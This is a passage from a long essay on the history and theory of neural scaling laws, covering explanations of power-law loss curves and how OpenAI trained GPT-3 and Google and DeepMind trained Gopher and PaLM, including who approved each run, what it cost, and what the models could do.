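*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* treats these as separate regimes. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) corrects that for linear models, which can be solved exactly. In these models, whichever resource is the bottleneck at a given moment has the slow, data-dependent exponent, and the other has the fast one. Either way, a lab learns that it must keep relieving the bottleneck, but not how much it will gain. Bahri and colleagues confirmed the exponent of 1 across several kinds of network, though some tests used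 only about a thousand parameters and others only about a hundred training examples. The link between the slow exponent and the dimension was much less clear on real images than on artificial data.

### Skills in order of usefulness

The geometric explanation does not account for abilities that appear suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues tried to explain both the smooth loss and the sudden abilities, using an idea close to Amodei's long tail. They suppose that a model learns separate facts and skills, which they call quanta, starting with those that are useful most often. If the k-th most useful quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), then after the model has learned the first n quanta, the loss it could still remove is the sum of the remaining shares, which falls as n^−α. If every quantum also takes up the same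 number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the model's size, and the loss follows a power law in parameters with exponent α.

They first built a test case to show that this can happen. They gave small networks 500 puzzles. In each one, the network had to work out whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones added up to an odd or an even number. Some puzzles came up far more often than others, following a power law. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, the common ones mostly first, but the average loss over all the puzzles fell smoothly.

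The evidence from real language models is weaker. In the Pythia family, a public set of models that differ mainly in size, the loss of the six smallest followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found. The largest model, with 6.4 billion parameters, did not fit the curve. For most individual tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes instead of just one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such tokens depend on several quanta, but they concede that a single smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by the parts of the smallest model that seemed to produce them, and checked whether the group sizes followed the expected power law. The slope was −1.24 instead of the expected −1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the test was very unlikely to fail.

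The relation between exponents is a harder test of the quanta model. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, the data exponent should be α/(α+1), where α is the parameter exponent, so it should always be the smaller of the two. A parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a data exponent of 0.071, but Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a related failure: the quanta model predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes alternatives in which learning one skill speeds up learning the next.

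If the quanta account is right, the loss keeps falling as long as there are rarer skills to learn and their usefulness keeps declining at the same rate. A lab could not check this in 2020, because it would have had to count skills that no model had learned yet.

### Theories from 2025 and 2026

Theorists still disagree about whether the power law comes from language or from the networks. Language is an obvious candidate because word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word appears about half as often as the first and the third about a third as often. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) connects word frequencies to scaling laws through a chain of assumptions about how vocabulary grows and how predictable longer passages are. It does not explain why the predictability of language follows a power law. In *Exact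 Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) assume Zipf's law, derive the curve for a toy model that predicts each token from the previous one alone, and match it to experiments on real text. They describe explanations from first principles as "limited" even for settings this simple.

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) give the best evidence that language is not the sole cause of the power law. They trained small transformers to predict the next point in random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. Nothing in this data follows a power law, yet the loss did, about as cleanly as it does for language. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) offers a possible explanation. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. When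 the overlap is strong, the loss from this interference falls in inverse proportion to the network's width, almost regardless of how common each feature is.

The transformers in the random-walk experiment had nothing to learn except a table of probabilities, yet they still produced a clean scaling law. The existence of a scaling law for language is therefore no evidence that larger models are learning to reason.

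Barkeshli and colleagues also criticise how researchers fit the curves. A power law with no floor, like those in the 2020 paper, can understate the true exponent by more than a factor of two. The loss is then improving faster than the fit suggests, but toward a limit that the formula omits. Researchers are still revising the form of the equation too. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the standard Chinchilla formula mispredicts the loss when data is very scarce or very plentiful, because it treats the effects of model size and data as independent. They restored a link between the two, which Kaplan's group had included in 2020, and cut the typical error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The more accurate formula helps labs plan training runs, and finding it required no theory of why the curve exists.

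Two recent theories predict the exponent for data. One of them, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026), traces it to softmax, the operation that turns a network's internal scores into probabilities. When the correct probabilities are sharply peaked, the loss in its toy models falls with an exponent of one third, whatever the details of the loss. The evidence from real language models is preliminary.

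*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* instead takes the exponent from the text. Its authors write that no earlier theory could predict the exponent for a modern language model trained on real language. They measured two things. One is how quickly the link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which they found to be roughly as n^−β. The other is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more of the preceding text, with the remaining uncertainty falling as n^−γ. The derivation is short:

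1. In a sample of P tokens, random noise hides any link weaker than about 1/√P.
2. The model can therefore use context only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
3. Putting that distance into the second law gives a loss that falls toward its floor as P^(−γ/(2β)).

For a collection of simple children's stories, the measured values γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. The exponents for models trained from scratch on each collection matched these predictions within the margin of error, and the team did not adjust anything to make them fit.

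Of these theories, this one comes closest to something a lab could have used in advance. A lab can measure how strongly distant tokens are linked in the text before any training, although it needs a trained model to estimate γ. But the theory covers only runs limited by data, and the experiments reached distances of a few tens of tokens, while current models handle 100,000 or more. In the Wikipedia text, the links weakened at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and the team used only the shorter range. If the theory is right, a run large enough to exploit the longer distances should follow a different slope, and a lab that had extended the curve from its small models would have mispredicted the loss.

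## 2019–2020: How OpenAI chose to train GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-2 in early 2019, took a billion dollars from Microsoft that July, published its scaling-law paper the following January and presented GPT-3 in May 2020. No public document records who approved the GPT-3 run or when. The most useful evidence is a talk one of the researchers gave three months after the results came out, an internal Microsoft email, and the credits in the GPT-3 paper. Nearly all the other evidence is the recollections of people who later founded OpenAI's competitors.

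### A model that translated badly

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-1, but almost the same design. Luan, who helped Alec Radford finish the paper, told Latent Space that the section on the model was about a paragraph long, and that he and Radford expected senior people in the field to hate the paper for its lack of novelty.

The team had tested GPT-1 by fine-tuning it separately for each task. With GPT-2, it instead wrote the task into the prompt and took the text the model produced next as the answer. Researchers call this zero-shot if the prompt contains no worked examples and few-shot if it contains several. Neither method changes the model's parameters.

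GPT-2's results were poor. Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, reviewed them in *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown* (2020). The GPT-2 team had compared the model's summaries with three sentences picked at random from the article. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-2 got 4% right. Brown said Radford struggled to write the GPT-2 paper because he loved getting the last bit of performance out of a system, and this one was terrible at the tasks. But the scores rose with model size. Brown called this a "rough prediction" that larger models would do better still, and admitted that the prediction had little evidence behind it.

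People disagreed most about the model's translations. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), an interview with an investor in his company, Amodei described giving the model five English sentences with their French translations, followed by a sixth sentence in English. The model continued in French. The translation was hardly better than looking up each word in a dictionary, and some people concluded that OpenAI had built "a bot that translates really badly". Amodei and his colleagues were impressed that the model had picked up the task at all. They had tried to keep other languages out of the training text, and about 10 megabytes of French remained in the 40-gigabyte collection.

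The sceptics were right that GPT-2 was a poor translator, and much better French translation was available elsewhere in 2019. Amodei's group cared that the scores were rising, but they had to assume the rise would continue, and a score that starts near zero can rise for a long time and still be useless. But GPT-2 also showed traces of many other abilities. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that when he gave the model a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line through the numbers, though not very well. One such trace might be luck, but several that all improved with size were a reason to try a larger model, even though there was no way to tell how large it would have to be.

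### Microsoft's billion dollars

On 12 June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates, the co-founder. The email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Scott, 2019), later became a court exhibit in heavily redacted form. Scott wrote that he had been wrong to dismiss the AI labs while they competed over games. They had since used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own version of BERT-large, a Google model with only 340 million parameters, even though it had Google's design to work from. Google was already using such models in its products, and Scott reported that one measure of how well its search engine answered questions had just risen by 10 percentage points. He thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms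 of ML scale".

Nadella's reply to the email suggests the deal was already under way. He answered the same day that the email explained "why I want us to do this", and copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. Confino (2024), however, writes in Fortune that this exchange ultimately set off Microsoft's investment in AI.

Luan gave the technical part of OpenAI's last pitch. He flew to Seattle with Altman and OpenAI's finance chief to meet Nadella, Scott and Hood, and brought a slightly larger version of GPT-2 that the team had finished only a day or two earlier. He had prepared examples that worked, but Nadella and Scott would then get to type whatever they liked. He lay awake all night, worried because a model's behaviour could change from one saved version to the next. Karen Hao's book seems to give Gates a larger part. Wink (2025), in notes on the book, writes that a GPT-2 demonstration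 was enough for Gates to approve the investment. Luan does not mention Gates, so Hao may be describing a different demonstration, or the story may have been simplified in the retelling.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. According to a New Yorker article quoted by ArtsJournal, the money allowed OpenAI to build a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs. In the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI says only that it trained the models on part of a cluster provided by Microsoft.

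Microsoft's executives shared OpenAI's beliefs the least of anyone known to have given approval, and Scott was a sceptic at first. But what they approved was an investment in the company. No account of the pitch mentions a plan for a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and the parts of Scott's email that the court released are about catching up with Google. Their approval made GPT-3 affordable, but there is no sign that they examined the case for training it.

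### The evidence before the run

Brown's talk is the best source on the order of events inside OpenAI. While he and others were starting on GPT-3, a separate group, many of them physicists, was working out the scaling laws. Brown called himself an "end consumer" of the group's plots, which helped shape the design of GPT-3. He also said that his team was already at work when Google's T5 model came out. That was in October 2019, three months before OpenAI published the scaling laws, so the project probably began before the analysis was complete.

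OpenAI must have had that analysis, at least in draft, before it began the final training run of the 175-billion-parameter model, because the run's settings depend on it. Brown and colleagues write that they followed the analysis in favouring model size over data. They compare RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, with an OpenAI model that used about the same compute but had 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

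According to Brown, OpenAI meant the run to test three predictions. The best supported was that the loss would keep following the curve. The second was that a larger model would make better use of examples in its prompt. OpenAI expected this because the scaling-law group had noticed that models predict better as they get further into a passage, and that larger models improve more along the way. The third was that a lower loss would mean better performance on actual tasks. This prediction mattered most to anyone who wanted to use the model, but it had the least evidence. Brown said the scaling-law paper did not cover it, so OpenAI had only its experience with GPT-2, where performance on every task the team had tried so far improved as the loss fell.

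Brown said these predictions, "proven out to some degree", were enough for OpenAI to invest in the larger run. Beforehand, he had guessed there was "maybe a 60% chance" that the loss would stay on the curve, while the physicists were more confident. He gave this number after he knew the result, but only a few months after, and it concerned a definite question.

Amodei's recollection that scaling was "a 50/50 thing" in 2019 is harder to use because the 50% seems to refer to a much larger hope than GPT-3. In the interview with Patel, he was explaining why he now sees a 90% chance of AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. The recollection is also hard to reconcile with *Improving AI*, where he recalled thinking that predicting the next word "just absolutely has to work". He may have been sure of the direction but unsure how far it would go. Or his memory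 may have changed with the occasion, since in 2023 he was explaining his confidence to an investor and in 2026 he was showing how much more confident he had become.

### What OpenAI put at stake

Big Technology reports that OpenAI gave Amodei 50–60% of the company's compute for GPT-3. The profile draws on more than two dozen interviews but does not attribute this figure to anyone, and it does not say how long he had that share or whether it included the Microsoft cluster. The profile describes the step up from GPT-2 as a hundredfold. Brown once spoke of a thousandfold increase in compute, but the GPT-3 paper supports the lower figure, with GPT-2 at tens of petaflop/s-days and GPT-3 at several thousand.

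Estimates of GPT-3's cost vary severalfold. The 2020 essay *Are we in an AI overhang?* calculated that the training run needed the equivalent of about 500 Nvidia V100 chips running for a year, which comes to $5 million at $10,000 per chip. Big Technology puts the cost of the project at "tens of millions of dollars".

Much of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. The lower figure is the price of 500 chips, without networking, electricity, buildings or staff. It also assumes that OpenAI could wait a year. To finish in weeks, OpenAI needed thousands of chips at once. At the same price, 10,000 chips would cost $100 million, though OpenAI could use them for other work afterwards. If it had rented chips at $2 an hour each, 500 GPU-years would have cost about $9 million. The seven smaller models took too little compute to explain much of the gap. Trial runs, failed attempts, testing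 and salaries probably explain more, since, according to Brown, the project occupied almost all of OpenAI's teams. Big Technology gives no breakdown, and OpenAI did not publish one with the paper.

Even at $50 million, the project would have used 5% of Microsoft's investment. A year earlier, the same amount would have been more than a third of all the money the nonprofit had ever raised. After July 2019 OpenAI could afford to lose the money, and the larger risk was to its other research. If GPT-3 had half of a 10,000-chip cluster, 500 GPU-years would take about five weeks without interruptions, and preparations would have taken many more weeks. During that time everyone else at OpenAI had to share the remaining chips, though no account names a project that had to wait.

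OpenAI also trained GPT-3 without improving the design first, though a lab that only wanted the best possible model might have waited. Brown said that GPT-3 used a "totally outdated architecture" and would have done much better with a newer one, and he considered T5 the best evidence for this. The team had kept close to GPT-2's design. This made the scaling laws a better guide, since the group had measured them on similar models, and it made the run a cleaner test of the effect of size.

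### Who believed in scaling, and who decided

In a February 2026 podcast transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Amodei recalled that in 2019 "a lot of folks inside and outside" did not believe in scaling at all. He and the colleagues who later founded Anthropic with him "made the case to leadership", who were starting to believe them and "ultimately went in that direction".

Luan remembers leaders who already wanted something like this. He described the "big swings" he pushed for as attempts at a few large scientific results, with little concern for novelty. He thought a research leader should move resources to whatever was working and shut down what wasn't. At Google, where he worked next, nobody could move chips this way.

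Karen Hao also describes leaders who believed in scale for different reasons. According to IBM's *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, an article based on her account, Sutskever thought that a large enough network with enough data would eventually develop humanlike intelligence. Altman saw scaling as the fastest way to dominate the field, and Brockman concentrated on the engineering. If Hao is right about Altman, he did not need to think a training run was very likely to succeed, because an even chance can look attractive to someone who expects a competitor to try first.

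The GPT-3 paper counts against the idea that Amodei's group had to persuade everyone at the top of OpenAI. Its credits describe Sutskever as "an early advocate for scaling large generative likelihood models", a technical term for models like GPT-3. Amodei is credited as one of the paper's writers and was still at OpenAI when it came out. When he gave his later account, he was running a rival company and, according to a report carried by To Vima, had recently compared OpenAI to tobacco companies.

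The accounts conflict less if they are about different beliefs. OpenAI's founders had agreed since 2017 that they needed enormous amounts of compute, but someone could believe that and still want to use it for games or robots. Amodei may have had to convince leaders to use it for language and other researchers to give up their chips. His phrase "inside and outside" leaves unclear whether the doubters were executives or fellow researchers. Neither he nor Luan has named any of them, and nobody has published an argument that an OpenAI employee made against the run at the time.

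Once the language models looked promising, Amodei and Brockman clashed over control of OpenAI's language-model projects, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach*. Both men thought the projects were worth having.

The public record suggests that the roles were roughly divided as follows. Kaplan and McCandlish supplied the forecast, Amodei led the project and asked for the compute, and someone above him approved it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever are the obvious candidates, but no source shows which of them made the final decision or whether they held a formal vote. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, but it is not known whether the directors approved the run, heard about it in advance or discussed it at all. Microsoft's part in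 the decision, beyond paying for the chips, is also unknown.

There is no public evidence of a safety review before training either. After GPT-2 came out, OpenAI's researchers monitored online forums where people discuss disinformation and malware, and found some talk of misusing language models but no successful attempts. They also consulted analysts about state-backed hackers. This work could have informed the decision to train GPT-3, but the GPT-3 paper presents it as part of an assessment of the model's effects, along with tests of the finished model for bias. The credits say that one person "red-teamed" the paper's policy sections, meaning that she looked for weaknesses in them as an opponent would. If anyone weighed the risks before the run, it was probably Amodei, who had a strong interest in safety but was also the one asking for the compute. Big Technology reports that he had no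 control over when OpenAI released its models.

### Eight models and a bug

The team could compare GPT-3 with seven smaller models to see how each ability changed with size. In one test, about 80 people per model tried to tell short news articles written by the model from real ones. Someone guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Parameters | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | How often people judged correctly |
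|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.6 | 76% |
| 350 million | 7.4 | 61% |
| 760 million | 16 | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 28 | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 55 | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 139 | 60% |
| 13 billion | 268 | 55% |
| 175 billion | 3,640 | 52% |

Each of the smaller models is about two or three times the size of the one before, but GPT-3 is more than 13 times the size of the next largest. When an ability appeared only in GPT-3, nobody could tell from these models whether it had developed gradually or all at once between those two sizes.

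About 60% of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team thought the archive's average quality was low, so it trained a classifier to recognise pages that resembled higher-quality sources and kept mostly those. This reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The team then added books, Wikipedia and an enlarged version of GPT-2's training set, and the model saw some of these sources two or three times.

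An archive of the web probably contains questions, and perhaps answers, from published tests. To remove them, the team searched the training text for any 13-word sequence that also appeared in a test. At first it deleted every document with a match, but this threw out whole books because of a single shared quotation. The team then changed the filter to cut only the matching words and about 200 characters around them. A bug made this filter fail on long documents, including books, which left test questions in the training text. The team noticed only when it analysed the overlap after training.

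To find out how much the overlap between test questions and training text had affected GPT-3's scores, the researchers scored it again on only the questions without overlap. On most tests the score hardly changed. They dropped several tests that appeared almost entirely in the training text, and marked two others with an asterisk. One of the two was Winograd, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The training text contained 132 of its 273 problems in a different format, and the score fell by 2.6% on the problems without overlap. The researchers acknowledged that this method has a weakness, because the questions without overlap may happen to be easier or harder than the rest.

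The team said it did not retrain GPT-3 because of the cost. If the $5 million estimate is about right, a second run would have cost half a percent of Microsoft's investment, so chip time was probably scarcer than money. OpenAI had planned its computing so that it could train the model only once, whereas a lab with spare capacity could have corrected the data and tried again.

### What GPT-3 could do

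The loss stayed on the curve, or very close to it, as Brown had bet it would with 60% confidence. Brown and colleagues found "only a slight (if any) departure" from the trend after extending it by two orders of magnitude, though they thought it might be starting to bend.

It was less certain that GPT-3 would do well on actual tasks, and its results were uneven. The GPT-3 scores in the table are few-shot, usually with between 10 and 100 examples in the prompt. Most of the earlier systems had the advantage of training on thousands of examples of the task. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches one by a person.

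| Task | GPT-3 | Best earlier result the team cites |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| Translating French into English | 39.2 BLEU | 35.0 BLEU |
| Translating English into French | 32.6 BLEU | 45.6 BLEU |
| Eight language-understanding tasks (SuperGLUE) | 71.8 | 89.0 |
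| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | 49.4% | 76.1% |

The trivia result is striking because the earlier system could search 21 million documents, while GPT-3 had only its parameters. The French result needs more caution because the team suspected that better translation systems existed than the one it had found. Still, GPT-3 translated into English about as well as specialised systems, although its predecessor had been described as a model that "translates really badly". GPT-3 was much worse at translating from English, probably because 93% of its training text was English.

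Critics quoted by Brown and colleagues had used the LAMBADA benchmark to argue against scaling. Doubling the size of earlier models had improved scores by only 1.5%, and the critics concluded that increasing hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 beat earlier models by 8 percentage points without any examples and by 18 with them. The examples helped because they showed that the answer should be exactly one word. The smallest model could not make use of this, and its score dropped by almost 20% when it was given examples.

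GPT-3 did no better than chance on the WiC test, however the team phrased the question. It was generally weak at comparing two sentences, and nothing in the loss curve had indicated this. Brown told his audience he did not know why the model had this weakness. The team suspected its design, because a model that reads only from left to right cannot go back over the first sentence after seeing the second.

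Accuracy on arithmetic improved far more sharply than the loss. The team gave each model 2,000 problems of each type and counted an answer only if every digit was right. The 13-billion-parameter model solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and less than 10% of anything harder. GPT-3 got 100% of the two-digit additions, 80% of the three-digit ones and about a quarter of the four-digit ones. The researchers searched the training text for the three-digit additions to check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, and found 17 of the 2,000. GPT-3's mistakes also looked like those of someone calculating, such as forgetting to carry a 1.

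The few-shot results do not show whether GPT-3 learned a task from its prompt or recognised one it had seen in training. Brown and colleagues thought the answer varied by task. Translation must have been learned from the training text. But few web pages are likely to contain exercises in removing random punctuation from the middle of a word, and GPT-3 could do this 67% of the time with examples in its prompt, compared with 8% without them. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* reports that workshop participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data.

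Amodei was most surprised that GPT-3 could write simple programs in Python. The paper does not report a programming test, and he said in *Improving AI* that the team had done no work toward this ability. He admitted that the model could have memorised much of what it wrote, but it could also adapt code to situations that did not appear in GitHub, the largest public collection of programs. The team looked through its data and found that Python made up between 0.1% and 1% of it. Amodei concluded that programming would improve enormously with more code and a larger model. The low percentage makes the result look a little more mysterious than it was. If the same share held for the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 trained on, the upper figure would mean 3 billion tokens of Python, about twice the entire training text of GPT-1.

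## 2020–2022: Why Google moved later, and how PaLM was trained

Google had most of what it needed to train a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. Its researchers had introduced the transformer in 2017, and it designed its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs). It also had long experience with language models. Jeff Dean, now its chief scientist, told Patel in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, a February 2025 interview, about a 2007 translation system that relied on counts of five-word sequences in two trillion words of text. But OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020, and Google did not announce a larger model of the same kind until PaLM, in April 2022.

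### The market for chips

David Luan blamed Google's later move on how it allocated chips. After leaving OpenAI, he led Google's language-model work for about a year and was one of the leaders of Google Brain, the company's main AI research group. He told Latent Space that Brain had a "credit marketplace", where the price of chips in internal credits depended on supply and demand.

Such a market suits a group that runs many small experiments, because nobody has to judge whose idea is best, but it works badly for one giant run. Whoever wants the run has to persuade about 20 colleagues to stop their own work, and a bid that large would also drive up the price for everyone else. The run therefore never collects enough credits to start, without any manager having to turn it down.

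Luan said that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, clearly wanted to do a run like this. Shazeer had given a talk, in 2017 according to the podcast's host, about wanting a trillion-parameter model. Luan thought Google should have given Shazeer "half of all of our TPUs", and that it would then have beaten OpenAI easily.

Luan saw the market only after he had left OpenAI, so he was inferring that it had also held Google back in 2018 and 2019. His numbers also don't fit together well, because the credits of 20 people would buy half of the chips only in a group of about 40, and Brain was much larger. To get that many chips, Shazeer would have needed the credits of half the department or an order from management.

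A comment by Dean supports Luan's account. In 2023 Google's parent company, Alphabet, merged Brain with DeepMind, its other AI laboratory. Dean said the merger let the company "pool the compute" for one large effort "rather than multiple fragmented efforts" (Goldman, 2024, *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean*). He was defending a reorganisation, but he had also helped to run the older, more fragmented system.

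Before PaLM, Google trained its large models GLaM and LaMDA on one pod each, a pod being a cluster of closely linked TPUs, according to *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022). A pod of third-generation TPUs, which Google introduced in 2018, had 1,024 chips. At the speed DeepMind later achieved with these chips, training a model with as many parameters as GPT-3 on as many tokens would have taken about 96 days on one pod, or 24 days on four. So in 2019 Google had enough hardware to train a model of GPT-3's size, if anyone had been able to reserve it for that long.

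### Caution, doubt and sparse models

When Patel asked how competitors had got ahead, Dean said that Google had looked at language models as a search company, and a search engine should ideally be right every time. The models made things up and were sometimes offensive. Google had an internal chatbot, Meena, which employees stuck at home during the pandemic enjoyed talking to over lunch. But the company did not appreciate how useful a chatbot could be for requests nobody would bring to a search engine, such as help with a note to the vet.

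This explains why Google didn't release a chatbot, but not why it didn't train a larger model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 before it had a product to sell. Caution may still have mattered indirectly, because managers who saw no use for a giant model had no reason to overrule the credit market to train one.

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was blunter in a talk at Stanford, published as Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025), where he said that Google "for sure messed up" by investing too little. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him more fully as saying that, after the transformer paper, the company "didn't necessarily invest in scaling the compute". He added that Google was too scared to offer chatbots to the public because they "say dumb things".

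Brin spoke for the whole company, but some of its most senior researchers had believed in scale for years. Dean told Patel that an early Brain network, probably 50 times larger than any before it, had persuaded him to keep enlarging networks. Shazeer said he had considered predicting the next word "the best problem in the world", because the web supplied almost unlimited text and a system that predicted very well could do nearly anything. Both men were speaking in 2025, so hindsight may have shaped their accounts. But Luan recalled worrying, while he was still at OpenAI, about Shazeer's talk of trillion-parameter models, so Shazeer's ambition, at least, was known early. OpenAI reportedly gave its leading believer in scale more than half of its compute, and nobody at Google had a comparable share.

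Shazeer did get his trillion parameters, in a different form, when he, William Fedus and Barret Zoph presented the Switch Transformer in January 2021. It is a "mixture of experts", a network that contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only one or a few of them. Such a model is sparse because it uses a small fraction of its parameters for any one token, whereas GPT-3 is dense and uses all of them. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scaling Language Models* that the largest Switch model had about 1.7 trillion parameters but took less compute than DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion. They also cite GLaM, a sparse model with 1.2 trillion parameters that outperformed GPT-3 across 29 language tasks with a third of the training compute.

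Google's interest in sparse models may have come partly from the credit market, since a researcher who can't get more chips has a good reason to look for designs that need fewer. Judging by GLaM, sparse models were also good engineering. But a lab that saves compute this way doesn't find out what a dense model can do with much more of it, which OpenAI learned from GPT-3.

The division of chips therefore seems to best explain why Google trained a giant dense model late, while caution seems to best explain why it released a chatbot late. But the evidence on chips comes mostly from Luan.

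### Gopher

DeepMind ran its own research from London and moved faster than Brain. In November and December 2020, about six months after OpenAI presented GPT-3, DeepMind trained Gopher on 4,096 TPUs for 920 hours. It used 300 billion tokens, as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. DeepMind published the results a year later and never released the model. In the paper, Rae and colleagues credit people by task, including three for "resource management", and list DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, among the research advisors. They do not record who approved the run.

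After training Gopher, the team discovered that it had made a mistake. It had stored the parameters in a low-precision number format to save memory. Many of the updates during training were too small to register in that format, so some layers barely changed over many steps, which made the model worse. The team tested a fix on a model with 417 million parameters and recommended it to other labs, but said that it could not afford to train Gopher more than once.

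Rae and colleagues used the same constraint in an argument about safety. They wrote that mistakes in pre-training are slow to correct because labs train large models so rarely, and that many harms may therefore be better addressed afterwards, through further training, monitoring or rules for particular uses. They conceded that this was an empirical claim. If a harm could not be fixed later, it would remain until the next model.

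### Two pods and 540 billion parameters

Google said it built PaLM to test Pathways, a new software system for spreading a single computation over thousands of chips, and to learn which abilities would appear as models grew further. It had announced Pathways in 2021 as a step toward one model that could handle many kinds of task, which Patel describes as Dean's vision. Narang and Chowdhery chose a dense transformer for PaLM, which they called a "well-studied, well-established recipe". This choice left fewer things that could go wrong in the first large test of Pathways.

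PaLM had 540 billion parameters. The team trained it on 6,144 fourth-generation TPUs in two pods, the largest TPU system anyone had used for training. Each pod held a complete copy of the model, split across its chips, and processed half of every batch of text. The pods then exchanged their corrections to the model's weights and applied the combined result, so the two copies stayed identical. The chips ran at 57.8% of their theoretical maximum speed, a record for language models of this size.

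The training text came to 780 billion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives

6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about eight times GPT-3's compute. According to the full PaLM paper, published alongside the announcement, the run took 1,200 hours on all 6,144 chips and another 336 hours on half of them, about nine weeks in total. The team trained two smaller versions on the same text, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters. The 62-billion-parameter model alone took almost as much compute as GPT-3.

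The main technical problem was that the loss suddenly shot up about 20 times during the large run, at irregular intervals and sometimes late in training. This had not happened with the smaller models. The PaLM team wrote that the model cost too much to train for them to work out a principled solution. Instead, the engineers restarted training from a copy saved about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of text. The loss did not spike again at the same point.

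The team first suspected bad text, but when they trained on the same batches from a different saved copy of the model, no spike occurred. The spikes came from a combination of particular text and a particular state of the model, and the team could not predict when that would happen. The remedy took little compute. Even if each spike had wasted 500 steps, 20 spikes would have used about 4% of a run of 255,000 steps. The remedy required people who were watching the loss and had the authority to rewind the run. It worked even though no one understood the cause.

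### What PaLM could do

With a few examples in its prompt, PaLM did better than earlier large models on 28 of 29 common English-language tests. It solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, when the prompt included worked solutions to get it to reason step by step. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that had trained on 7,500 such problems and could use a calculator. Children aged 9 to 12 averaged 60%. Narang and Chowdhery suspected that part of the gain came from the decision to split every number into single digits.

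The team also tested PaLM on BIG-bench, a collection of more than 150 tasks that many researchers had contributed to test the limits of language models. Average performance on 58 of them rose steadily as the model's size multiplied and showed no sign of levelling off. Performance on individual tasks was much less regular. For each task, the team drew a line through the scores of the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter models and extended it to 540 billion. On about a quarter of the tasks, the largest model scored more than 10 percentage points above the line.

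Someone at Google using the results from the two smaller models could therefore have predicted the average fairly well but been badly wrong on one task in four. Researchers later disagreed about whether such jumps are real or an effect of the scoring method. The PaLM results could not settle this because PaLM had no model between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters.

### Who led PaLM, and who approved it

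Aakanksha Chowdhery, Sharan Narang and Jacob Devlin shared first authorship of the PaLM paper. The announcement thanks dozens of colleagues and names five advisors, including Dean, who then led Google's AI research. Shazeer was on the team, along with Fedus and Zoph, who had worked on the Switch Transformer. The team also included Luan, who had left Google by the time of the announcement, and Rewon Child, who had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI.

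None of them has explained publicly how the project got 6,144 chips from a system that Luan said could not concentrate them. Dean is the most likely person to have approved it, since he had the authority and an interest in showing that Pathways worked. If so, PaLM got its chips partly because it was also a test of infrastructure, and the case for larger language models did not have to be enough by itself. This is a guess based on the credits and the stated purpose. The announcement gives no budget, approval date or account of what other teams gave up. Its ethics section describes tests of the finished model for bias and other risks, but mentions no review before training.

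### Chinchilla

In late March 2022, less than a week before Google announced PaLM, DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which implied that PaLM was much too large for its compute. To find how a lab should divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens, the DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways.

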